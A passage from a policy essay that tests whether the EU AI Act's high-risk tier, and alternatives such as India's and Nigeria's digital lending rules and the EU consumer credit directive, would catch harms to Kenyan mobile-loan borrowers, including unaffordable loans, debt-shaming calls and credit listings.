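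Fines under the EU AI Act are much larger than those under Kenya's data protection law. A company that breaks the main high-risk duties faces up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A small lender with a turnover of KSh 5 billion could be fined up to KSh 150 million, 30 times Kenya's KSh 5 million cap.

### When the duties start

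The high-risk duties for uses on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The lawmakers said this was mainly because the technical standards that companies could follow to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise companies.

The standards were late. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

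A lender already using a model on the start date may have even longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the duties apply to systems that were on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Lenders regularly retrain their models on newer loans, so it matters whether retraining counts as a substantial modification. If it doesn't, a lender could keep an old system exempt from the duties for years by updating its weights without changing its design.

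The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026), but it did not release a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, says the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the guidelines' treatment of pricing, fraud checks and sole traders could still change.

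The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, so the duties will start at least six years later. The EU began work before most of the harms it had in mind were well documented, but it has not put rules into effect much faster than Kenya.

### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest category for uses of AI, "high-impact" AI, covers systems that can significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and are used in one of the areas the law lists. Loan screening and hiring are among the law's named examples. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it is, the company must manage the risks, be able to explain results, protect users, have a person supervise the system and keep records. These duties resemble the EU's, but the highest fine is only 30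 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

California regulates automated decisions without sorting AI into tiers. Privacy regulations that the state approved in September 2025 apply to companies that use software to make significant decisions about people, including decisions to provide or deny "financial or lending services". These companies must tell people about the software beforehand, explain how it reached a decision if asked, and in many cases let people opt out. Companies already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover any technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so an expert scorecard that refused loans by itself would count, whether or not it was AI. However, the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, including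 much of the data that ordinary lenders hold.

### Kenya's AI bill

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 defined its high-risk tier much more broadly than the EU did. The tier covered systems used in whole sectors, including finance, and the bill left the criteria for which systems count to later regulations.

A tier that covers all of finance has some advantages for mobile lending. Nobody would need to argue about whether a pricing model is separate from a scoring model, or whether a check on shared phones is mainly about fraud, since all of these are used in finance. The tier could also cover software for advertising loans and chasing late payers, which the EU's credit entry leaves out. Lenders would find it harder to avoid their duties by describing a product differently.

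But a sector is a poor guide to risk. Read literally, the tier would treat a bank's spam filter or a tool that forecasts a branch's cash needs the same as a model that refuses loans to millions of people. Later regulations would presumably have to narrow the tier, so whoever wrote them, rather than Parliament, would make much of the decision. Lenders would not know their duties until then, which could take a long time, since the regulations under the December 2024 lending law took about 22 months.

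A Senate committee recommended against the bill in October 2026. The recommendation makes the bill unlikely to pass in its original form, although it was not a vote on the bill. Kenya therefore has no law that sorts AI systems by risk. Lenders' models remain subject to section 35 of the Data Protection Act and, for banks, the Central Bank's September 2026 warning about AI in lending.

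## Which of the harms would the high-risk tier have caught?

The EU's high-risk tier would have caught only some of the harms to borrowers. It covers refusals based on a credit score fairly well. It also covers the model that approves an unaffordable loan, but it doesn't require the loan to be affordable. It almost entirely misses the calls to relatives and the automatic listing of people who defaulted on small amounts.

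To see why, imagine that the EU AI Act had applied in Kenya, with all its duties in force, when a woman who sells vegetables in Nairobi borrowed KSh 1,000 from an app lender. (In reality the duties start in December 2027 and don't bind a lender with only Kenyan customers.)

### One loan, stage by stage

A borrower gets a loan offer on her phone. She already owes money to three other lenders, but she applies and lets the app read her contacts and text messages. A model trained on past loans estimates her chance of default at 10%, so the lender sends her KSh 1,000 for 30 days at a fee of KSh 150.

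When the loan falls due, the borrower can't pay. A collector calls her sister, whose number the app copied from the borrower's phone, and tells her about the debt. The borrower buys less food to pay two of her other lenders, but not this one. After 90 days, the lender's software flags her KSh 1,150 debt and reports her to a credit bureau. A year later, a bank refuses her a KSh 5,000 loan because her bureau score is too low.

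Of the systems in this story, only the lender's scoring model and the bureau's score are on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The software that sent the offer doesn't assess her creditworthiness. The code that copied her contacts and flagged her debt follows fixed instructions, and a person made the call.

The high-risk tier helps with a harm only if the lending system is on the list of high-risk uses, one of the tier's duties addresses the cause, the injured person has some remedy, and a regulator can find out about the harm. The table shows whether each harm meets these conditions under the AI Act alone.

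| Harm | Does it involve a listed system? | Does a duty act on the cause? | What does the injured person get? | Would a regulator find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loan she can't afford | Yes, the lender's model | Weakly, through risk management | An explanation at most | Probably not |
| The call to her sister | No | No | Nothing | No |
| The negative listing | No | Hardly | Nothing | No |
| The bank's later refusal | Yes, the bureau's score | Partly | Notice and an explanation | Fairly likely |

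### The loan she couldn't afford

The lender's model is clearly on the high-risk list. The European Commission describes a creditworthiness evaluation as an assessment of a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe. "Ability" seems to mean affordability, but a model trained on past repayments can't distinguish people who repaid easily from people who repaid by going without food.

The duty to be accurate wouldn't change this. In the earlier example of a perfectly accurate model, 900 of 1,000 borrowers repaid. Suppose that 150 of them did so by cutting back on food. The lender has a financial reason to keep them, since each brings in KSh 130 after handling costs. If it refused all 150, it would give up KSh 19,500 and turn its profit of KSh 15,000 into a loss of KSh 4,500. (The 150 is an invented number, since the surveys of borrowers don't give a rate per loan.)

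The duty to check for bias doesn't address unaffordable lending either. A lender passes if its model treats men and women alike, even if it gives both loans they can't afford. Checking for bias might even lead the lender to approve more people from groups it used to refuse. Many of them would probably gain, as rejected applicants in the Nigerian trial did when the lender there approved them at random, but some would take on debts they couldn't repay.

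These gaps follow from the reason for listing credit scoring as high-risk. The Commission explains that a score often determines whether a person can get essential services, and it singles out discrimination as a danger. This reasoning applies to people whom lenders wrongly turn away, but lenders accepted most of the people who are over-indebted.

#### Could the risk management duty fill the gap?

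The best reply is that the provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them. Going without food or medicine is a health risk, and it has been foreseeable in Kenya since 2017, when borrowers told interviewers they were doing so to repay their loans. A lender can reduce the risk in the model's design, for example by counting an applicant's other debts or by training the model to predict repayment without hardship. On this reading, a lender that ignored the evidence would be breaking the law.

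This is a good argument, but a lender could get around it in several ways. The duty covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not financial loss. Someone who sells her phone to clear a debt has lost money, but it is hard to say which right the lender has infringed. The lender also decides for itself how much remaining risk is acceptable, because credit scoring needs no outside audit, and the technical standard that might have guided that decision hasn't been published yet. A determined regulator could probably use the duty against a lender that never looked for hardship, but it would have much more trouble with one that found hardship and judged it acceptable.

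The fundamental rights impact assessment would add some information, because the lender must describe the specific harm that groups of borrowers could suffer. An honest lender would have to write that some customers may go without food. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, suggests that organisations could consult representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society groups. This optional consultation would help, because lenders' own records show repayments but not skipped meals. The lender only has to notify the regulator of the assessment and doesn't need approval before it starts lending.

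The borrower would get an explanation at most. She could argue that the decision to approve her loan had harmed her health, and ask what part the model played in that decision. She might learn that her steady M-Pesa activity had counted in her favour. The Act doesn't entitle her to compensation or require the lender to reduce the debt.

A regulator probably wouldn't notice that a borrower had bought less food to repay her loan. It would see that the model predicted 100 defaults and 100 occurred, but nothing in the lender's logs would show what she had cut back on. The regulator would have to ask borrowers.

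### Could the ban on exploitation apply?

Unlike the high-risk duties, the Act's ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which have to hold:

- Someone markets or uses an AI system.
- The system exploits a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.
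- It materially distorts the person's behaviour, whether or not anyone intended this.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition fits our borrower fairly well, because the Commission says that over-indebtedness may count as a specific economic situation even when it is temporary. One of its examples is an algorithm that aims adverts for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble. A phone lender could do much the same using M-Pesa balances instead of postcodes. If software sent the vegetable seller her offer because it had detected that she was short of money and in debt to three lenders, the offer might well be illegal.

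The ban would be much harder to apply to the decision to approve her. She applied for the loan, and a model that ranks applicants by risk normally steers a lender away from people in trouble. That could change if a lender trained its model on profit. The Malawian lender's most profitable customers were people who paid late and incurred the fees, and a model that learned to select such people would come much closer to exploitation.

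Lenders would have other defences. The Commission says that targeting people by the brand and model of their phone, or the size of their city, isn't enough to fall under the ban, because these traits don't identify a particular vulnerable group. A lender that used only data from the handset could rely on this. Loan systems that use a client's economic status to protect and support them also generally fall outside the ban, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

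The lender would also say that a KSh 1,000 loan can't do significant harm. But the Commission's criteria include the cumulative effect of several actions, the number of people harmed and how vulnerable they are, so four small loans to someone already short of food could count as significant harm. Her lawyers would still have to show that the AI system changed what she did, and she might have taken a loan from any lender that offered one.

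Software that only targets loan adverts is outside the high-risk tier, yet the Commission uses a case of such advertising to illustrate banned exploitation. An advertising model can therefore be either illegal or almost unregulated, depending on how the lender uses it.

### The call to her sister

The tier would barely have covered the call, because ordinary code copied the address book and a person used it. Its rules could apply to the copying only because lenders said they collected contacts for credit scoring. The provider of a high-risk model has to document where its training data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The lender also has to make sure that the data it feeds into the model are relevant, so it would have to justify taking a whole address book to calculate a score.

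A lender might succeed in justifying its collection of borrowers' contacts. If its model had found that people who save their contacts with both a first and last name repay more reliably, as Tala's chief executive once said, the paperwork would make collecting this data look legitimate. The paperwork wouldn't cover the calls to those contacts, because the calls aren't part of the scoring system.

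Data protection law deals with the calls directly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes, may not collect more than it needs, and may not later use the data in a way that conflicts with those purposes. It also needs a legal basis for using the data. The sister has no contract with the lender and never agreed to anything, so a lender would struggle to find one. Kenya's Data Protection Act produced a similar result in the Zerox case, where the Data Commissioner awarded compensation to an emergency contact, and the AI Act would have added nothing to that award.

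The sister would most likely be the one to tell the regulator about the call. The CFPB, the US federal regulator for consumer finance, received about 207,800 complaints about debt collection in 2024, according to its *FDCPA 2025 Annual Report* (2025). A yearly count like this at least lets a regulator follow the problem over time, and Kenya doesn't seem to publish one for lenders. The high-risk tier wouldn't produce one, because providers and deployers report on AI systems, not on what their collectors say on the phone.

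### When software does the chasing

Debt collection is harder to classify once AI does part of the collector's job. HES FinTech's *AI in Debt Collection*, a vendor's overview of the 2026 market, is mostly about scoring software that decides which late borrowers a lender contacts first. It compares HES FinTech's own CollectionAgent with products from Symend and InDebted. No one has shown that any of the Kenyan cases described earlier involved such software, but app lenders already have the repayment records it would need.

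It is unclear whether scoring late borrowers by how likely they are to pay is a high-risk use. The wording of the credit-scoring entry seems to fit, because such a model assesses a person's ability and willingness to pay for credit. But the reason for the entry, access to essential services, doesn't fit someone who already has the loan. The Commission also excludes software that monitors existing loans for early signs of default, but its example covers only a lender's internal risk control, so it doesn't settle the matter for software that triggers phone calls. The draft guidelines on credit scoring don't mention debt collection.

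A lender would probably decide that its collection model was outside the tier, and it wouldn't have to tell anyone. Even if a lender used one model both to approve applicants and to choose which borrowers to chase for repayment, the second use might escape scrutiny. The Commission would treat that model as high-risk, but it says that when a score has several purposes, the compliance check should cover only the high-risk one.

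If a lender trained a model to choose which of a borrower's contacts to call, using records of which calls had led to payment, the model would probably pick mothers and employers. It would then be a direct cause of debt-shaming, unlike any model in the documented cases, but the list of high-risk uses would probably still not cover it.

Software that writes messages or talks to people on the phone comes under the Act's transparency duties. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, links these duties to the risk of impersonation and deceit. The sister would have to be told that she was talking to a machine, and the provider would have to mark the voice as artificial, but these duties would not stop the machine from telling her about the debt.

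Automated calls also let lenders profitably chase a debt for longer. Recovering 30% of a KSh 1,000 loan brings in KSh 300. If a call by an employee costs KSh 20, 15 calls use up the whole gain. If a call by software costs KSh 1, the lender can ring 100 times and still keep KSh 200. These call costs are hypothetical, but any large fall in the cost per call would have the same effect. Borrowers with tiny debts would be the most exposed, because it has never been worth chasing them for long.

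The worst uses may fall under the ban on exploitation. The Commission's guidelines mention AI-driven harassment as a cause of distress and insomnia. A voice agent that threatened a heavily indebted woman with arrest until she borrowed elsewhere to pay would probably meet all four of the ban's conditions, and the ban also covers harm to other people. But a polite voice agent that calls six relatives a day and asks them to pass on a message might only have to disclose that it is a machine. The Act has a middle tier with real duties for credit scoring, but probably no such tier for debt collection.

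### The listing and the refusal

The lender's software reported our borrower after comparing two dates, so the listing involved no AI. The high-risk tier would affect listings only indirectly. The provider of a bureau score must build it on data that are as free of errors as possible, so a bureau that trained a score on the mistaken listings MicroSave found would have to deal with the errors. But this duty covers the data used to build and test the score, so it doesn't give the borrower a right to correct her own entry or stop a lender from refusing everyone with a listing.

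The high-risk tier best fits the bank's refusal a year later. The bureau's score is on the list, and William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's reading of the draft guidelines, confirms that this is so whether the lender or a third party provides the model. The bureau would have to test its score for accuracy and bias. The bank would have to tell the borrower that it uses a high-risk system, and she could ask for an explanation, which would make it easier for her to complain. The regulator would have the bank's impact assessment. The bank might still refuse her, since a score can be accurate and unbiased and still be low because of one unpaid phone loan.

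#### The SCHUFA ruling

EU data protection law already covered such scores before the AI Act existed. The main case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually called the SCHUFA ruling, after a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

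Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The German court asked whether calculating the score was already such a decision. If it wasn't, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give her one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice found that all three conditions of Article 22 held:

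- The calculation was a decision, because the GDPR uses that word broadly enough to include the result of working out someone's creditworthiness.
- Software alone made it, since SCHUFA generated the score automatically from personal data.
- It affected the woman significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

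This was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court reached this result even though a bank employee had made the final decision to refuse the loan, as the commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* points out. Companies therefore can't avoid the rule by having one firm calculate the score and another sign the refusal.

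A bureau whose scores play this role must now qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, rest on their explicit consent, or be authorised by a law that contains safeguards. Borrowers rarely have a contract with a credit bureau, so the bureau will often need such a law. People don't have to object first, because the Court treats Article 22 as a ban that applies automatically.

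The large Kenyan bank that gives the bureau's score 85% of the weight almost certainly draws strongly on that score. In the EU, the bureau would therefore be making an automated decision about our borrower, even if a bank officer signed the letter. Kenyan courts don't have to follow the ruling, but they could reasonably adopt the same reading because section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act is very similar to Article 22. This reading would also avoid the dispute over which scorecards are AI, because Article 22 covers any automated processing.

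It is less certain that the ruling covers a plain negative listing, because the Court was dealing with a prediction and a listing records an unpaid debt. But a lender whose software refuses every listed applicant is making an automated decision, and the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of one. The yes-or-no check that caused most of the early exclusion in Kenya would therefore come under data protection law, even though it is outside the high-risk tier.

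German law, which the judgment quotes, also limits which unpaid debts a lender may hold against someone through a bureau's score. A debt can count if, for example, a court has confirmed it or the debtor has acknowledged it. Otherwise the debtor must normally have had two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and a warning that the debt might reach a credit bureau, and must not have disputed it. A rule like this is more useful against careless listing than any duty in the AI tier. Kenya's equivalent is a single notice, which lenders mostly didn't send under the 2013 rules. (The German court doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR, so it may not last in its present form.)

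Individual complaints are slow. The woman complained in October 2018, and the Court of Justice did not rule until December 2023, after which the case went back to Germany.

#### What an explanation has to contain

A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with the explanation itself. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the check, and the next court asked what it had to do to comply.

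According to the CJEU's press release on its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't learn much from it. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation.

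Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 15%. In the type of model described earlier, our borrower's weighted features add up to −1, which gives a 27% chance. Without the old phone loan they would add up to −2, which gives 12%, and the bank would have lent to her. A good explanation would tell her that this one debt changed the decision, and give her a reason to check whether the entry was correct. The €10 monthly payment in the Austrian case was similar in size to her KSh 1,000 loan, so the small sums in phone lending shouldn't exclude borrowers from this right.

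The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so it matters mainly when a person has played a real part in the decision. The GDPR would already give our borrower much of what she gains in the last row of the table. Neither right does much for someone harmed by getting a loan.

### Careful lenders and abusive ones

A tier that depends on a system's use also places heavy duties on lenders that do no harm. For example, one lender might use a trained model, check what applicants owe elsewhere and never read their contacts, while another uses a points scorecard written by its credit officers, ignores other debts and rings borrowers' relatives. The first would have to meet every high-risk duty, but the second might have to meet none, because its scorecard is probably not AI.

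Lender A could add to its duties by being more careful. If it builds a second model to estimate whether applicants can repay without hardship, that model is high-risk too, because it also evaluates their ability to pay.

Compliance would cost small lenders the most per loan, because documentation and testing cost much the same however many loans a model scores. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs KSh 5 million a year. A lender that makes 5 million loans would pay KSh 1 per loan, while one that makes 50,000 would pay KSh 100 out of a fee of KSh 150. In the earlier calculation, this would lower the smaller lender's break-even default rate from 11.3% to 2.6%.

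The EU's 2026 amendments eased the rules for smaller companies. According to Orrick, they extended simplified documentation, more proportionate quality management and special limits on fines to companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Licensed digital lenders in Kenya have an average loan book of about US$5 million, so most would probably qualify. The relief depends only on a lender's size, so a small firm that harassed borrowers would get it too.

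There is a reasonable case for treating lenders alike, because the high-risk tier is supposed to work before anyone gets hurt, when a regulator can't yet tell a careful lender from an abusive one. A careful lender also already does much of what the tier requires. These reasons justify the same duties for two lenders with similar models, but they don't explain why Lender B should escape those duties.

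### Were the tiers ever meant to do this?

Defenders of the Act could say that this test is unfair, because nobody designed the high-risk tier to replace credit or privacy law. In the EU it applies alongside the GDPR and consumer credit rules that require lenders to check whether a borrower is likely to be able to repay. The tier only has to deal with what those laws don't cover well, such as an untested model or one that works badly for some groups.

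This is a fair description of the EU, and it explains most of the gaps in the table. But it also means that the tier doesn't protect borrowers by itself, so its value depends on the laws around it. Kenya's laws are weak on these harms. The duty to check affordability exists only in a draft, the ban on using contact lists to collect debts doesn't cover banks, and fines under the Data Protection Act are capped at KSh 5 million.

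In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, Latif (2026) argues that Kenya's AI bill would have done little to fill a gap in the Central Bank's 2022 rules, which acknowledge lending by algorithm but don't regulate how the algorithm reaches its decisions. On personal data, the bill simply told companies to comply with the Data Protection Act. Latif considers this insufficient because companies often train models on data that people gave for another purpose, and the Act's consent rules don't deal with that properly. Lenders would have had to explain their decisions only if they used high-risk systems, and the bill left the definition of "high-risk" to later regulations. The bill also gave neither the Central Bank nor any other financial regulator a seat on its advisory committee.

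Latif also criticises the bill for giving injured people no route to compensation. The bill would have given an applicant refused a loan because of her address a right to an explanation, but no right to sue for damages. Latif contrasts this with the EU, which had planned an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025, and the EU's updated product liability rules don't cover purely financial loss. A European borrower seeking compensation for a wrongful refusal would therefore probably have to claim it under the GDPR, much as Kenyans harassed by debt collectors have had to rely on the Data Protection Act.

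## What rules could catch harms that a list of uses misses?

Lawmakers could deal with the harms outside the high-risk tier in four main ways. They could add debt collection to the list of high-risk uses, regulate the whole loan regardless of what software the lender uses, require lenders to check that borrowers can afford their loans, or impose extra duties on any lender whose results are bad. Each approach has a working example, though few regulators have measured the effects.

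### Adding debt collection to the list

The European Commission can add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list without a new law. *Article 7* sets two conditions. The system must be intended for one of the eight areas on the list, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of systems already listed.

Debt collection might fail the first condition. The closest area is "access to and enjoyment of" essential services, which contains the entry for credit scoring. A borrower being chased for a debt already has the loan, so access is no longer the issue. The Commission could reply that "enjoyment" must mean something more than access, and that a lender who calls a borrower's family interferes with her enjoyment of the service. That is a reasonable reading, but a lender would surely challenge it in court. If the court rejected it, the European Parliament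 and the Council, which represents the member states, would have to pass a law to add a new area.

The Commission has to consider eleven criteria for the second condition. The table applies them to software that chooses whom to call about a late loan and then makes the calls.

| Criterion | Debt-collection software | Favours listing? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Recovering overdue loans | Neutral |
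| Extent of use | Vendors sell it, but nobody seems to have counted the lenders using it | Unclear |
| Data | Repayment records and possibly the phone numbers of people who never borrowed | Yes |
| Autonomy | A voice agent can call without staff approving each call | Yes |
| Harm so far | The documented harassment in Kenya came from human collectors | Weakly |
| Possible extent of harm | Each call is cheap, so one lender could reach thousands of relatives | Yes |
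| Ability to opt out | A relative never opted in | Yes |
| Imbalance of power | The borrower owes the caller money and is often poor | Yes |
| Reversibility | A lender can't make an employer forget about a debt | Yes |
| Benefits | Cheaper collection could lower prices, and reminders help people who forgot to pay | No |
| Existing EU law | The GDPR already restricts calls to relatives | Probably not |

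The evidence of harm is the weakest point. The Commission doesn't need a proven injury, because it can also rely on "significant concerns" backed by reports or documented allegations. But the Kenyan allegations are about people, not software, using copied address books, so they show only what software could do if it took over the job.

Existing law counts against adding collection software to the high-risk list only if it gives people *effective* redress. The woman in the SCHUFA case waited more than five years for a ruling on her credit score. Repeated calls to a borrower's family also seem at least as harmful as a wrongful refusal of a small loan. The Commission could therefore justify adding collection software now, but it could also reasonably wait for cases that involve the software itself.

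The list can be changed fairly quickly. The Commission has to consider once a year whether it needs changing. Once the Commission adopts a change, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three, under the procedure in the European Union's Digital Omnibus. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Lenders could use this provision to argue for taking credit scoring off the list.

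The yearly review depends on what the Commission hears about. Companies that provide high-risk systems must report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights law. Companies that sell collection software have no such duty, because their software isn't on the list. The Commission would have to learn about harms from that software through complaints, journalists or researchers.

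If a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers people's health or rights, the Act also lets national regulators order the company to deal with the risk. For example, a regulator could accept that the perfectly accurate scoring model described earlier complies, but still order the lender to change it because borrowers skip meals to repay. The regulator would need evidence of the skipped meals, though, and the power doesn't extend to systems outside the high-risk tier.

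Adding debt collection to the list of high-risk uses would also not change the AI Act's definition of AI, which requires inference. A script that texts everyone in a borrower's address book on day 31 infers nothing, so it would still fall outside the high-risk tier.

### Regulating the whole loan

India and Nigeria regulate digital lending as an activity, so their rules apply whether a trained model, a simple script or a person does the work.

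The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, issued guidelines on digital lending in September 2022 and consolidated them in May 2025. They cover banks as well as non-bank lenders, while Kenya's licensing rules leave out banks. The main rules for a phone loan are:

- The money must move directly between the lender's bank account and the borrower's, without passing through the company that runs the app.
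- The app may not read the phone's contacts, call logs or files. It may use the camera, microphone or location once, to sign up a customer who consents.
- The lender must record the borrower's age, occupation and income before lending, and may not raise a limit without the borrower's consent.
- The borrower has a cooling-off period in which to return the money without a penalty.
- The lender must tell the borrower who will collect the debt before that person makes contact.

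A separate circular from August 2022 bars lenders and their agents from harassing anyone to recover a loan, including by intruding on the privacy of a borrower's family, referees and friends. Under these rules, the vegetable seller's lender would break the law by calling her sister, whether the app had copied the sister's number or the seller had typed it into a form, and even if a voice agent made the call.

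India's rules would not have prevented the borrower's negative listing, because they require lenders to report every digital loan to a credit bureau, with no minimum like Kenya's. CGAP recommended requiring lenders to report both good and bad loans, but only above a minimum size that would exclude the smallest first loans. Regulating the whole loan brings every stage within the law, but it does not ensure that the rule for each stage is a good one.

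Nigeria regulates digital lending through its consumer protection regulator, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, whose digital lending regulations took effect in July 2025. Lenders must register, may not issue automatic loans that customers did not request, and must meet requirements on data and fair treatment. Violators face a fine of up to 100 million naira (about US$65,000) or 1% of turnover, and the regulator can bar their directors for up to five years. Barring directors may well deter more than the fine, because an abusive lender can replace its app with one under a new name more easily than the people behind it can change their identities.

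There is little evidence that either country's rules worked. India's government told Parliament that Google removed more than 2,500 loan apps from its store between April 2021 and July 2022, and more than 2,200 between September 2022 and August 2023. That is about 156 a month before the guidelines and 183 a month in the year after them. These figures suggest that abusive apps were still appearing in large numbers, but they don't show that the rules failed, because removals also depend on how hard Google looked. Neither country seems to have published data on digital loan complaints that would allow a comparison of the years before and after its rules.

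The main objection to such rules is that the worst apps never apply for a licence, so the rules bind only the lenders who do. To address this, India has had an online directory of the apps that regulated lenders use since July 2025, so borrowers can check an app before installing it. But the Reserve Bank publishes what lenders submit without verifying it, and someone who needs money within the hour may not check. App stores can use such a list more systematically, much as Google asks Kenyan loan apps for proof of a licence.

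### A duty to check that the borrower can pay

The EU's new consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires lenders to thoroughly assess a consumer's creditworthiness before agreeing to lend. They must do so "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. The AI Act treats the credit score as a source of risk, but it doesn't require the lender to calculate it for the borrower's benefit.

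The lender has to use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, according to the European Parliament's summary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vegetable seller earns KSh 15,000 a month after paying for her stock. She spends KSh 12,000 on food, rent and school costs and owes KSh 2,400 a month to her three other lenders, which leaves KSh 600. The new loan requires KSh 1,150, so she would be KSh 550 short. A model trained on past repayments could still approve her, but a check on her income and expenses would show the shortfall.

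The directive covers the kinds of loan that make up most phone lending. Business Review reported that it includes credit of less than €200 and overdrafts repayable within a month, which its predecessor left out. A European version of M-Shwari or Fuliza would therefore have to carry out the assessment. If software makes the assessment, the consumer can ask for a person at the lender to step in.

Three features limit what the directive would do for borrowers like those in Kenya:

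- It protects only consumers, meaning people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or business, as Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* (2026) explains. If the vegetable seller borrowed to buy tomatoes for her stall, as many digital borrowers do for their businesses, she would have no protection.
- The information the lender collects must be proportionate to the size and risk of the loan. That keeps small loans affordable to make, but a lender could argue that a loan worth €7 justifies almost no checking.
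- The assessment looks at whether the consumer is likely to meet the payments. Someone who will meet them by going without medicine might still pass. Kenya's draft framework sets a stricter test, since a borrower must be able to repay "without financial hardship", in the wording that TechCabal quotes.

The European Union directive's limits on data are narrower than they first appear. A lender may not use social networks as an outside source of information when it assesses a consumer. A separate article bars it from processing social network data, or sensitive data such as health records, that it finds in a credit database. A phone's address book is probably not a social network in this sense, though a lender would have more trouble explaining why a list of friends counts as relevant financial information. These limits do not apply to the collector's call.

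It is too early to judge the effects, because the rules have applied only since 20 November 2026. They also depend on national laws, since a directive binds governments and not lenders. Countries had until 20 November 2025 to pass these laws, and in January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing the deadline. On 1 October, it gave 16 of them, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, two more months to finish, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). The other 11 member states had presumably finished by then.

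The actual situation may be a little better. Vixio's tracker had listed France as finished since September 2025, so some of the 16 may have passed most of the law and still be arguing over the rest, or may have notified it late. No count from after 20 November seems to be available.

Businesses object mainly to the cost. Austria's retail trade association, the Handelsverband, welcomed the protection against over-indebtedness but warned of expensive paperwork and less choice in how customers pay (*EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*, 2026). Shops are affected because the directive also covers "buy now, pay later" offers. The cost objection is stronger for very small loans, because a check costs roughly the same whatever the loan's size.

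### The case for and against a fixed list

All three of these approaches still fix in advance which activities the law covers. Some scholars think the AI Act's list is too rigid. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) supports regulating AI by risk but argues that important parts of the Act don't do so. He criticises its closed, predefined categories, among other things, but thinks regulators can correct much of this in how they apply the Act.

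*Taking AI Risks Seriously* (Novelli et al., 2023) argues that categories based on broad fields of application can misjudge how large a risk is. It proposes assessing specific scenarios instead, taking into account who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and how different risks interact. Under this approach, a scoring model could get a higher risk rating at an app that lends to people who already have four loans than at a bank that checks applicants' other debts.

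The best argument for a list is that companies can know their duties before they act. Kaplow (1992) made the general case in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis written long before the AI Act. A precise rule takes more work to write than a vague standard, but it is easier for people to follow and for courts to apply, so it is the better choice for conduct that happens often. Digital lenders make millions of similar loans, so by this reasoning they should have a clear rule. A scenario-based rating would require a regulator to examine lenders one at a time, and Kenya's Central Bank has struggled just to process their licence applications.

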